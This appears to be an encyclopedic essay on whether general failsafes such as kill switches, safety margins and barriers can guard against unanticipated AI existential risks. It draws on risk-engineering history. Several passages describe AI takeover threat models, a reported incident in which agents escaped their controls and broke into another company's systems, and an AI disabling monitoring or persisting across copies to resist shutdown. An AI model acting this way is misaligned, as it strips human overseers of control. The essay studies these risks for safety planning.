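# Whether general-purpose failsafes can guard against unanticipated existential risks from AI

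## Background: safeguards against dangers nobody has listed

Some safeguards work without anyone having to predict the specific danger. A lifeboat is useful whether the ship hits an iceberg or its engine catches fire, because the passengers have to get off in either case. Its builders don't need to know which accident will happen, whereas vaccine makers must know which disease they are targeting before they can start.

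In most work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, researchers describe a way in which AI could lead to disaster, then look for a remedy that fits. A general-purpose failsafe is a measure that would still help in a disaster nobody had described beforehand. Engineers have long built such measures, such as lifeboats, into ships, reactors and factories. Whether anyone can build them for AI, where the disaster might be the end of humanity, is an open question.

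### Existential catastrophes and the pathways to them

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including a permanent loss of control over its own future. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, defines it more abstractly as an event that permanently and drastically reduces the ability of intelligent life from Earth to "create or sustain value".

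To count as existential, a catastrophe must be permanent, which is the hard condition to meet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three end states that meet it: humans are extinct; civilisation has collapsed and the remaining people have no capacity to restore it; or people live on, perhaps comfortably, with no meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and no realistic way to regain it. A financial crash or a regional war does not qualify, and neither does an unprecedented worldwide disaster if the survivors can rebuild and govern themselves. Evidence that AI could do enormous damage is therefore not enough to show that it could cause an existential catastrophe.

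A pathway is a causal route from the development or use of AI to such an end state. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a pathway as a hazard, an event and a consequence. In one of its examples, taken from fiction, the hazard is a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human), the event is that the AI makes biological weapons and builds drones, and the consequence is extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki use a longer chain: harmful effects in the real world, their spread, failed attempts to intervene, a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and failure to recover. They want a separate argument for each link. A long chain helps designers of safeguards because breaking any one necessary link stops the pathway, though other pathways may stay open.

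A listed pathway is one that somebody has described well enough for others to plan against it. All the rest are unlisted, including any that people suspect only in the vague form of "something could go wrong with AI in finance". Four are familiar enough to sketch:

- An AI system whose goals conflict with human ones gathers power and resources, which help with almost any goal, until people can no longer stop it.
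- Someone uses AI to design and produce a pathogen deadlier than anything in nature.
- A state that expects AI to give a rival military dominance attacks before that can happen, and the war goes nuclear.
- Companies and governments under competitive pressure hand one decision after another to AI systems, each of which follows its instructions, until human wishes no longer steer the result.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe versions of the takeover, the war and the gradual handover. They add the misuse of an obedient AI by a group that wants to rule the world, and a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until it collapses. They count 100 million deaths, or something morally comparable, as a catastrophe, which is well short of existential. But their point that the scenarios rest on different assumptions also applies to existential risks,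 so a reader who finds an AI takeover far-fetched has little reason to dismiss the war. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report finds substantial uncertainty about how far AI raises the real-world risk from pathogen weapons, because anyone who wants one still faces practical obstacles in making it.

### Targeted safeguards, general safeguards and failsafes

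A targeted safeguard protects against one described pathway. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders against the genomes of known pathogens. That may stop a would-be bioterrorist, but it does nothing about war or misaligned AI. A general safeguard is one that people hope will work across many pathways, without knowing in advance which will occur. For example, the ability to cut the power to a data centre would help against both an AI system that pursues its own goals and one that criminals have hijacked.

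Safeguards vary in how general they are. A DNA check covers many pathogens, while a lifeboat is no use on a ship that explodes. The lifeboat's builders assumed that the ship would sink slowly and that a small boat would be safer than the deck.

A failsafe is a general safeguard that takes effect once something has gone wrong, either by bringing a system to a safe state or by limiting the damage. One of Jebari's examples is a nuclear reactor that shuts down in a serious emergency without any action by an operator. The safe state is whatever condition the designers consider less dangerous than continuing to operate. For a reactor or a factory machine, it is usually "off", but an airliner at cruising height has no safe state that is so easy to reach. The usual assumption is that off is safe for AI, and the best-known proposal for a failsafe is emergency shutdown, which means stopping AI systems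 quickly from outside. The press and the drafters of bills call it a "kill switch". A rule that slowed all AI development would also be a general safeguard, but it would not be a failsafe because it would take effect before anything failed.

### Prevention, response and resilience

To cause human extinction, a catastrophe has to start, grow and reach everyone. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg described a layer of defence for each stage. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe strikes, response lowers the chance that it becomes global, and resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

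Prevention, response and resilience all have counterparts in AI. For its superintelligence scenario, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* relies mainly on prevention, saying that developers should halt work on a model when it comes close to automating AI research to a dangerous degree. OpenAI's emergency procedure is an example of response. The company overhauled it after its own AI agents escaped their controls in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the new procedure, described in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026), a monitoring AI reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An example of resilience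 would be a region that can still grow food and pump clean water after AI-run attacks have taken down power and communications across the world.

Because the layers come one after another, the chance that a given danger ends in extinction is a product (the bar means "given"):

P(extinction) = P(start) × P(global | start) × P(extinction | global)

If each layer fails one time in ten, the danger gets through all three one time in a thousand, and halving any one layer's failure rate halves the overall rate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a budget for reducing extinction risk should usually give every layer enough to make a difference, and that the worst dangers are those against which all three are weak. But the formula uses each layer's failure rate given that the earlier layers have failed, which may differ from its usual rate. If an AI system disables the monitoring before doing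 harm, the response layer will fail far more often than one time in ten, whatever its record on ordinary accidents.

The scheme covers only extinction, though Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that other outcomes could permanently cut short humanity's prospects. A gradual loss of human influence fits the three layers awkwardly. It need not begin with an acute disaster, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, so there may be no clear point at which to start a response. Resilience then has to include the ability both to survive and to regain control over decisions.

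### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of research on existential risk in the 2010s, a small field covering asteroid strikes, nuclear war, pandemics and new technologies. Jebari noticed that most of the attention went to "known and tangible risks". One reason is that it is much easier to think about how to make nuclear war less likely than about an event nobody has described. Another is that people tend to picture the worst case as the worst event in the historical record, even though that event had no precedent when it happened. Jebari called unforeseen extinction events "black swans", after Nassim Taleb's term for rare, high-impact surprises. Jebari knew of no explicit strategy against them and proposed borrowing one from safety engineering.

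That argument concerned existential risk in general, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also addressed AI specifically. One of their categories is the "unseen risk", in which a fairly small number of people set off a catastrophe without knowing that their activity could cause one. They thought this most plausible with unprecedented technologies, and listed advanced AI first among their examples. AI is therefore one of the most discussed dangers and also a likely source of dangers that nobody has listed.

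Working from a list of dangers is still the normal approach. The chapter on risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert review, has eight headings, including cyberattacks, loss of control and effects on the labour market. A later section covers building societal resilience. There is a decent case for listing dangers, because people can test a remedy for a named danger, estimate its cost and make somebody responsible for it. It is hard even to tell whether a remedy for an unnamed danger has helped.

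### Why it became practical in 2026

Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, recounts how a largely academic question became a political one in September 2026. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned, citing existential risk. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower progress at the frontier, and within days its co-founder Jack Clark suggested mandatory kill switches. A bill to require them was already before the US House of Representatives, and the Senate blocked another that month. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reported that there had been little movement towards any federal standard by 19 November.

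The proposals' backers expect them to work even against dangers nobody has listed. When the sponsors introduced the House bill in July, they presented it as an answer to two recent incidents and to "any future incidents" in which a deployed model goes rogue or has insufficient guardrails (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, was more guarded. He told Hall that a factory has one big switch that stops every machine, but for AI the switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Scribner adds that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system that works to evade them.

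### Three separate questions

Arguments about general failsafes can easily confuse three questions. The first is whether the list of pathways to existential catastrophe is incomplete in a way that matters. Every list leaves something out, but an omission matters only if the missing pathway is likely enough to worry about and the remedies for the listed pathways would not also stop it.

Someone could be sure that the list of known dangers has dangerous gaps and still doubt that any measure could cover them. A lifeboat helps whatever caused the shipwreck, because shipwrecks have so much in common. It is not obvious that the routes from AI to existential catastrophe do. A rogue system in a data centre and a slow handover of decisions to AI share very little, and a switch that stops the first may be useless against the second.

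Even if a failsafe works against dangers nobody has described, its reliability is hard to estimate. Shipbuilders know how well lifeboats work because many ships have sunk, but there is no record of existential catastrophes to learn from. Any estimate has to come from smaller accidents and from arguments about how closely those resemble an existential catastrophe.

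## What "unanticipated" means, and the evidence that the list is incomplete

A danger can take people by surprise even when it was on their list. They may have judged it too unlikely to bother with, or never asked what would happen if it struck together with something else. Someone who warns of unanticipated dangers from AI could therefore mean any of four things:

- Nobody has imagined the pathway.
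- People have imagined it but dismissed it as impossible.
- Every failure along the pathway is familiar, but nobody has considered them in combination.
- The pathway is familiar, but people have badly misjudged how likely it is.

Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, use roulette to distinguish possibilities a person has never imagined from those she has considered and dismissed. A European wheel has the numbers 0 to 36, and an American wheel has an extra pocket marked 00. A player who has never heard of American wheels can lose to a result she never imagined. A player who knows about them but wrongly believes she is at a European wheel has thought of 00 and ruled it out. Mentioning 00 would help the first player, but the second already knows about it and needs to look more closely at the wheel.

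Combinations of failures are hard to cover because there are so many of them. A list of 24 failures yields 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. Most are presumably harmless, and nobody will write a scenario for each. Yet the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another, unforeseen interactions between minor failures are bound to cause disasters eventually. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* applies this theory to AI and illustrates it with a global supply chain so finely optimised that a small disruption could bring down the whole system.

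NASA lost two Space Shuttles and their crews to dangers its engineers already knew about. The O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, could fail in the cold, as happened on Challenger, and foam from the fuel tank could damage the craft, as happened on Columbia. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett write in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that people underestimated both dangers, largely because earlier flights had gone well and nobody had validated the models properly.

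A longer list would fix only some of these problems. It helps most when other people know about a danger but the planners don't, which *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) counts as a separate type of surprise. The planners then only need to add the missing entry. For pathways that nobody has imagined, the list improves one entry at a time, and there is no way to tell when it is complete. A dismissed pathway may already be on somebody's list, and it will stay dismissed until someone reconsiders it. Combinations multiply faster than anyone can study them. Adding entries also doesn't correct the probability of a pathway that is already listed with the wrong one.

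### Unseen and latent risks

A large number of people can also cause a danger without knowing it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this a "latent" risk, as opposed to an "unseen" risk, which a fairly small group sets off unknowingly. They put the boundary between small and large somewhere between 100,000 and a million people. For so many to stay ignorant, the damage probably has to be indirect or delayed. No latent risk has threatened extinction so far, but people used asbestos widely before anyone realised that it made people ill, and countries burned fossil fuels on a large scale for decades before anyone realised that this contributed to climate change.

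AI could produce both unseen and latent risks. If a laboratory trained a model with a dangerous ability nobody foresaw, the risk would be unseen, but there would at least be a single organisation to stop. The risk would be latent if the harm came from millions of people relying on AI for ordinary decisions. Nothing would trigger a warning, and by the time people noticed the harm, the remedy might be to withdraw AI systems that nearly everyone used.

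To guard against both, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend norms of careful risk management at any institution whose work could plausibly be dangerous, and regular horizon scanning, which is an organised search for new dangers. Scanning adds pathways to the list so that prevention can target them. It helps only if the warnings reach people who can act on them, and organisations have failed to pass on such warnings before.

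### What researchers put under "other"

In August 2020, three researchers tried to find out which scenarios specialists thought most likely. They sent a survey to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, either at the field's leading organisations or independently, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how probable it was that each of five scenarios had been responsible:

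- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence, and the systems fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- Developments in AI worsen a war between humans.
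- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios", which got the highest median, 20%, against 10% to 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios. Its mean was 25%, against 15% to 18%. Specialists who accepted the premise of a catastrophe thus typically put a fifth to a quarter of the probability outside the five scenarios that the field talked about most. This doesn't mean they expected the catastrophe to come from outside the list, because "other" can cover any number of scenarios and, going by the means, the five together still took about three quarters of the probability.

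They disagreed widely about the rest. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Since they started working on the subject, 69% had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system, the field's favourite scenario.

Some respondents described what they had in mind under "other". Most of those scenarios had no public write-up, and the rest had received less attention than the five. So a good part of the "other" share came from pathways that somebody had already thought of but had not described well enough in public for anyone else to plan against them. A longer list is the right way to fix that problem.

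These numbers are only a rough guide, partly because the scenarios overlapped, so two respondents with the same view could have divided it between them differently. The survey also defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Technically, a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation in 2050 would count if a safe advanced AI would have prevented it. The surveyors had intended to include such cases but could not tell whether respondents had read the question that way. Some of the "other" share may therefore reflect failures to build useful AI rather than unlisted routes from AI to catastrophe.

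The respondents were not confident in their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as sure as they would be about a fair die). The survey is also more than six years old, so it is better evidence that the 2020 list had gaps than that today's list does.

### Pathways that have joined the list

Some of the missing write-ups have since appeared. In 2020, most discussion pictured an existential catastrophe as a sudden event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions in elections, markets and the networks of trust that hold a society together. None of these disruptions is existential, but each leaves the systems a little more fragile. Because the systems depend on one another, a fairly modest shock can eventually start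 a chain of failures from which civilisation does not recover.

Nearly every part of this scenario was already known. Disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses were all on lists of AI's social harms. Kasirzadeh argues that researchers treated social harms and existential risks separately and seldom asked how the former might lead to the latter. The philosopher Toby Ord, a leading writer on existential risk, defined an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, explicitly excluding "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Anyone who adopted that definition ruled out the accumulative pathway from the start. The scenario is therefore a combination of familiar failures, and arguably a dismissed pathway as well.

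*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which people lose influence over the main systems of society as AI improves step by step, because present trends and incentives continue. It requires no collapse, triggering shock, hostile AI or single breakthrough. The paper generalises from earlier studies of how AI might affect individual systems, including one published in 2018, so parts of the pathway were in print seven years before the general version.

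By 2026 these scenarios were established enough to attract criticism as a group. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats them as a new class, names at least four accounts that belong to it, and focuses its critique on those by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that all the accounts assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence shrinks. A newly listed pathway deserves study, but being listed does not establish how likely it is.

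### How much of the list a planner sees

The most thorough inventory of AI risks is *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues gathered every general classification of AI risks they could find. By the March 2026 version, they had extracted 1,725 entries from 74 documents and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as fraud, competitive dynamics and AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones.

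The classifications cover an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range from one to 20. A planner who relies on a typical list will therefore miss about two thirds of the subjects already documented. Only 7% of the classifications include risks from AI systems interacting with one another, although Slattery and colleagues expect such interactions to become more common. Slattery told MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, that decision-makers who relied on incomplete overviews might "develop collective blind spots".

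This is the kind of surprise Aven describes in which the knowledge exists but has not reached the people who need it, and the repository is a remedy for it. The repository is less informative about pathways to existential catastrophe. Most of its 1,725 entries describe risks that are far from existential, such as plagiarism, and people classifying the risks of chatbots have little reason to discuss nuclear war. Slattery and colleagues also did not record how likely or severe each risk is or how the risks interact, so readers cannot use the repository to find a pathway whose risk has been misjudged or a dangerous combination of risks.

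According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the inventory grew from about 770 entries in August 2024 to more than 1,700 by December 2025. This growth mostly reflects how much people have written and how much of it the team has collected, rather than new dangers. Different classifications repeat one another, and one of the documents the team added in December 2025 was a British government paper from 2023.

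Merging lists of risks from different papers will not fill a gap that all the papers share. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI in *AI going rogue?* They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They are sceptics who would like researchers to spend less time on worst cases and more on how society uses AI. But if the literature seldom looks at companies and infrastructure, it probably omits or poorly describes the risks that arise through them.

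### Engineers' lists and the accidents that followed

Engineers have a longer record of writing lists of failures and then finding out what they left off. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they write down every accident scenario they can identify, estimate the chance of each and add up the results. Benjamin and colleagues, two of whom worked at NASA or one of its contractors, compared such estimates with what later happened to rockets and reactors. They call the difference "unknown and underappreciated" risk, and express it through a ratio:

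K = total risk ÷ known risk

A K of 1 means the list captured everything that mattered, while a K of 5 means four fifths of the real danger was missing from the engineers' estimate.

| System | K in early operation | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rocket | about 1 | Built from an earlier rocket, with its unreliable parts replaced |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 | New design, moderately strong time pressure |
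| Space Shuttle before the Challenger accident | about 5 | Complex system, significant time pressure |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | Compared with a risk assessment from 1975 |
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | about 10 | Extreme time pressure early in the Cold War |

For the Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues started from an analysis by Hamlin and colleagues, which estimated in hindsight how dangerous each flight had been, using a risk model that included the lessons of both accidents. Benjamin and colleagues then removed those lessons to see what a careful assessment would have found at the time. Some real assessments did much worse. In 1982, a contractor estimated that a flight had between a one in 1,000 and a one in 10,000 chance of killing the crew, whereas models from after the Columbia accident gave a chance of between one in 61 and one in 90.

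The 1975 reactor safety assessment predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 there had been three in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one in 5,000, four times the predicted rate. Two of the three occurred within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction. But only Fukushima arose from a danger that the assessment had covered. The assessment had left out the possibility that a control room would lack adequate diagnostic equipment, as Three Mile Island's did, and Chernobyl involved operator errors of a kind that risk analysts did not yet model. If only Fukushima is counted, the rate is about one in 15,000, so the assessment was roughly right about the dangers it covered.

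For complex systems with little or no operating experience, Benjamin and colleagues think the unknown and underappreciated risks are typically four times as large as the known ones, which makes K equal to 5. The gap was widest where people used new technology, scaled designs up beyond their experience, worked under time pressure, and put cost or schedule ahead of safety. Much of that description fits frontier AI companies.

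However, these ratios don't justify multiplying an estimate of existential risk from AI by five. The ratios apply only when the known risk comes from a full assessment, consistent with years of experience of similar systems, and no such assessment of AI exists. An estimate based largely on guesswork could just as well be too high. Most of the data also comes from spaceflight, and the rocket figures depend on the method used to calculate the early failure rate. Other methods have given both higher and lower results.

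The Shuttle evidence also concerns misjudged dangers more than missing ones. Benjamin and colleagues attribute both accidents to underappreciated risks rather than unknown ones, so a longer list of risks would not have saved either crew. They reason that thorough testing and fairly mature technology had removed most of the unknowns before the first flight.

In all four rocket launch programmes for which Benjamin and colleagues traced the trend, the total risk halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each hidden fault as soon as it caused trouble. People can learn from small AI failures in the same way, but they will discover faults that appear only in an existential catastrophe too late to fix them.

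### Could the list be complete after all?

Someone might object that the list that matters is the list of possible end states, which is short and already complete, even though the routes to an existential catastrophe may be endless. If the three end states that Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish (extinction, collapse and disempowerment) cover everything, planners could work backwards from those and ignore the routes.

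This is partly right, because a measure that helps people survive the loss of a harvest can work regardless of what destroyed it. But whether the list of outcomes is complete depends on how we define what is worth protecting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, whereas Kasirzadeh's covers only humanity. If some AI systems turned out to be sentient, a future of vast suffering among them might not be one of the three endings.

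Existential outcomes are permanent by definition, so any safeguard has to act before one occurs. Extinction could follow from a pathogen or a war, and people can't work out from the outcome alone what to look for beforehand or which step to prevent. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that avoiding one existential outcome does not show that people have avoided the others. For example, humanity could survive every pandemic and still lose control of its future.

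Another objection is that "other" mostly holds variants of pathways already on the list. The evidence for this is fairly good. In one of the survey's five scenarios, AI systems chased easily measured goals while humanity lost some of its influence, and gradual disempowerment seems closely related. Kasirzadeh's pathway combines familiar parts. Slattery and colleagues fitted 87% of their entries into the 24 subdomains and put the rest aside because the descriptions were too thin or did not describe a risk. No entry was left out for lack of a category, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they had revised the categories until all the relevant entries fitted.

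Even so, two pathways can belong under the same heading and need different remedies. Designers could address the problem of easily measured goals by giving AI systems better goals, but that would do little against gradual disempowerment, which can happen even if every system does what its owner wants. The 2020 list therefore had an important gap if pathways are classified by the remedies they need. Deciding how much weight planners should give to gaps that nobody has found yet is a separate and harder problem.

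The remedy for a known risk sometimes works against its variants too. After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit so that astronauts could repair damage from foam. The inspections also protected crews against damage from tiny meteoroids and space debris. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that work on known risks also reduces unknown ones, but only when the protection is generic. A fix designed only for the exact details of one accident would not have reduced the other dangers.

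## What makes a safeguard general, and what makes it a failsafe

NASA's inspections of the Shuttle in orbit are one of many ways in which engineers protect people without first identifying the danger. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, listed 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four categories:

- Inherently safe design removes a danger altogether, for example by using materials that can't burn.
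- Safety reserves make a structure stronger than the calculations say it needs to be.
- Safe fail means arranging for a system to do little harm when it breaks down.
- Procedural safeguards are things people do, such as training operators.

Möller and Hansson argue that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes these methods easier to understand. Under risk, people know the probabilities, as roulette players do. Under uncertainty they don't, and they may not even know the possible outcomes. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) classes almost all real decisions, including engineers', as decisions under uncertainty, because a new kind of failure is always possible.

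Inherently safe design gives the strongest protection of the four, but it is also the narrowest. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), a plant built without combustible materials is inherently safe against fire, whatever else happens in an accident, but it can still release radiation. A plant would be inherently safe without qualification only if its designers had eliminated every inherent hazard, which the agency thought impossible for reactors of a practical size. Designers also have to know what a hazard is before they can remove it, but they can add a safety reserve without that knowledge.

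### Margins

Jebari illustrates a safety reserve with a bridge. Engineers calculate that it can hold 100 tons, but the authorities allow only 50 tons on it, or only 10. If C is the calculated strength, L the permitted load and s the fraction of the strength that the bridge really has, it stands as long as:

s × C ≥ L

If a bridge can hold 100 tons, it can lose half its strength and still stand under a 50-ton load limit, or nine tenths under a 10-ton limit. The cause might be rust, poor steel, a calculation error or something nobody has thought of. Only the amount of strength lost matters, so Jebari can say that the method does not rely on knowing the source of the failure.

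Engineers intend margins to work this way. Hansson lists five things safety factors are supposed to compensate for: heavier loads than expected, worse materials than expected, imperfect theories of how a structure fails, "possibly unknown failure mechanisms", and human error. Statistics can help with loads and materials, at least when they are not extreme, but it is hard to see how a calculation could include a correction for the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong.

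The bridge's margin still has limits. If a ship knocks out a pier, the bridge may lose all its strength, and then no load limit will prevent a collapse. Hansson also points out that engineers typically choose each safety factor with a particular failure mechanism in mind, such as permanent bending or metal fatigue. The margin therefore covers unknown causes of a familiar kind of failure, in which the load exceeds the remaining strength.

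Jebari applies the idea to humanity, whose large numbers, wide distribution and diversity act as a margin against extinction. For example, farmers prefer animals that grow fast and produce tender meat, but if all the animals are alike, one unknown pathogen could kill a large proportion of them. Since nobody can predict which differences will matter, Jebari recommends against maximising diversity with one threat in mind.

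Margins are harder to apply to AI systems because there is seldom a figure like the 100 tons. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to model how a typical frontier company controls the coding agents it runs internally. The documents describe plenty of monitoring and review, but they don't show whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of code changes, or whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast the agents act. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how much margin a company has, if any.

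### Barriers

Safety barriers are physical or institutional obstacles that prevent a failure or reduce the damage. Jebari sets three conditions for a series of barriers. Each should be sufficient on its own. They should be independent, so that the failure of one does not cause another to fail. They should also be as diverse as possible, so that whatever breaches one does not automatically breach the next. For example, a medieval fortress had a moat, high walls and defenders with boiling oil, so attackers who found a way across the water still had to get past the walls.

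Safeguards can be independent without being diverse. Two identical locks on a door are independent in Jebari's sense, because breaking one does not break the other, but a burglar with the right key can open both. The Titanic could stay afloat with four of its 16 watertight compartments flooded, but the compartments were all alike, and the iceberg opened more than four. The ship also had lifeboats, a different kind of barrier. The owners believed the ship was unsinkable and so had provided enough for only about half the people on board, and about 1,500 people died.

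Sweden's plan for nuclear waste comes closer to meeting Jebari's conditions. Engineers will seal the waste in copper canisters, surround these with clay and bury them deep in rock. Hansson says the usual standards of probabilistic risk assessment would not require all three barriers. The plan includes all three because the copper might fail in some way the calculations left out. The clay or the rock should then still hold the waste, and neither has to be designed for the specific fault in the copper.

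### An exact definition of generality

The margin and the barriers are each general over a set of pathways, meaning that their effect does not depend on which of those pathways occurs. More precisely, let e(p) be the fraction by which a safeguard reduces the chance that pathway p, once under way, ends in catastrophe. The safeguard is general over a set S if e(p) is the same for every p in S.

Real safeguards rarely have exactly the same effect in every case, so it is more useful to ask for a minimum effect, m:

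e(p) ≥ m for every p in S

Suppose lifeboats cut a passenger's chance of dying by 90% when a ship leaks slowly and by 60% when it catches fire. For these two dangers, m is 60%. Requiring m to be above zero also rules out measures that do nothing, which would otherwise count as perfectly general because their effect is the same for every danger. A safeguard can be very general but very weak, so anyone who proposes one should say how many pathways it covers and how much it helps.

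There are two ways to make a safeguard general, and a formula in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) helps to separate them:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the source of the danger, vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is how much the two come into contact. In a pandemic, for example, the hazard is the pathogen, poor hospitals are a vulnerability, and crowded cities increase exposure. Liu and colleagues think researchers focus too much on hazards. Blocking one route to an existential catastrophe may have little or no effect on its overall probability if other routes remain open.

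One way to make a safeguard general is to block a shared requirement, something many pathways need to succeed. If every pathway in S needs computing power, cutting it off stops them all, including those nobody has described. In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Turchin (2018) proposes a broader shared requirement. Turchin says that global risks, apart from natural disasters, arise when a dangerous technology reaches a dangerous actor, such as a terrorist with a virus or a programmer who overestimates how well he can control an AI. Preventing the two from meeting would stop a wide range of catastrophes, and Turchin suggests that general measures "may even help to prevent unknown risks".

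The other way is to protect whatever the catastrophe would harm. Lifeboats do this for passengers, and food stocks do it for people who lose a harvest. Jebari's proposal, permanently occupied underground refuges, would do it for a small part of the human population. These measures reduce vulnerability or exposure, so their designers need to know very little about the hazard.

Both approaches leave some pathways uncovered. Gradual disempowerment can occur without a dangerous actor of the kind Turchin describes. Cutting off computing power works only while the pathway still depends on that power. If an AI system has already helped someone release a pathogen, shutting the system down won't stop the disease from spreading. Food stocks keep people alive but don't restore their influence over their government.

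Generality is therefore relative to a set of pathways. The IAEA made the same point about reactors when it said that "fail-safe" has a meaning only for a stated kind of failure in a stated situation. Planners can check whether a safeguard covers each listed pathway, but for unlisted ones they have to assume that the danger will need what the safeguard blocks, or will do the kind of harm it protects against. Some of these assumptions are much safer than others. For example, any AI system trying to do harm will probably need electricity at the time, but it probably won't need a human accomplice. Planning for unlisted pathways is possible mainly because people can debate such assumptions without describing the pathways themselves.

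### Stopping safely, failing with less harm, and carrying on

Engineers and the public use "failsafe" for three kinds of behaviour that require different designs. In the first, a fault puts the system into a safe state without anyone having to notice it or decide what to do. For example, air pressure holds a train's air brakes off, so if a hose bursts, the pressure falls and the train stops. *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Leveson, 2006), describes a deep-sea vessel that uses electromagnets to hold its ballast in place. If the power fails, the ballast drops and the vessel rises to the surface. Both examples fit the US Department of Energy's definition of *Fail-Safe*, under which a system becomes safe, and stays safe, when a component fails or loses the energy that activates it.

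A lifeboat limits the harm when nobody has managed to stop a ship from sinking. Jebari calls this approach "safe fail" and contrasts it with systems that people claim are failsafe. Aircraft designers use it for engines mounted under the wing. An engine that loses several fan blades can shake violently enough to destroy the wing, so designers make the mounting break first, letting the engine fall away.

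A spare engine lets an aircraft keep flying after an engine fails. This is a useful safeguard, usually called fault tolerance, but it isn't a failsafe because it neither brings the aircraft to a safe state nor limits the damage from a crash. Even specialists use the term "failsafe" loosely. Leveson, for example, lists this kind of redundancy under "fail-safe design in aviation".

Fault tolerance can make an AI system harder to shut down. A company might run copies of a model in several data centres so that its customers never lose the service. Anyone who wanted to stop the model would then have to stop every copy. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how the law handles the power to halt machines, Perez (2026) warns that stopping an AI agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere.

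Unlike an air brake, an emergency AI shutdown that somebody must order is not fail-safe by the IAEA's definition. The IAEA calls a component fail-safe only if its failure leads directly to a safe condition, and excludes cases in which the failure has to activate some other system. Leveson would call such a shutdown an active safeguard, because it depends on someone or something detecting the problem. She advises that where designers can't arrange for a system to fail into a safe state or move there passively, the detectors must be extremely reliable.

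### Which state is the safe one?

A failsafe can bring a system to a safe state only if such a state exists. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, says that designers should define the safe conditions for each application. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", but Perez notes that it does not say what counts as one.

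In some systems, a sudden stop is dangerous. At a chemical plant, it can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. An aircraft's safe state is on the ground, and pilots can get there only if most of the aircraft keeps working, so designers fit several engines and duplicate the flight controls, as the automation company Azbil explains. Some aircraft are too unstable for any pilot to fly unaided. They carry simpler analogue backups that do less than the main system but keep the aircraft under control.

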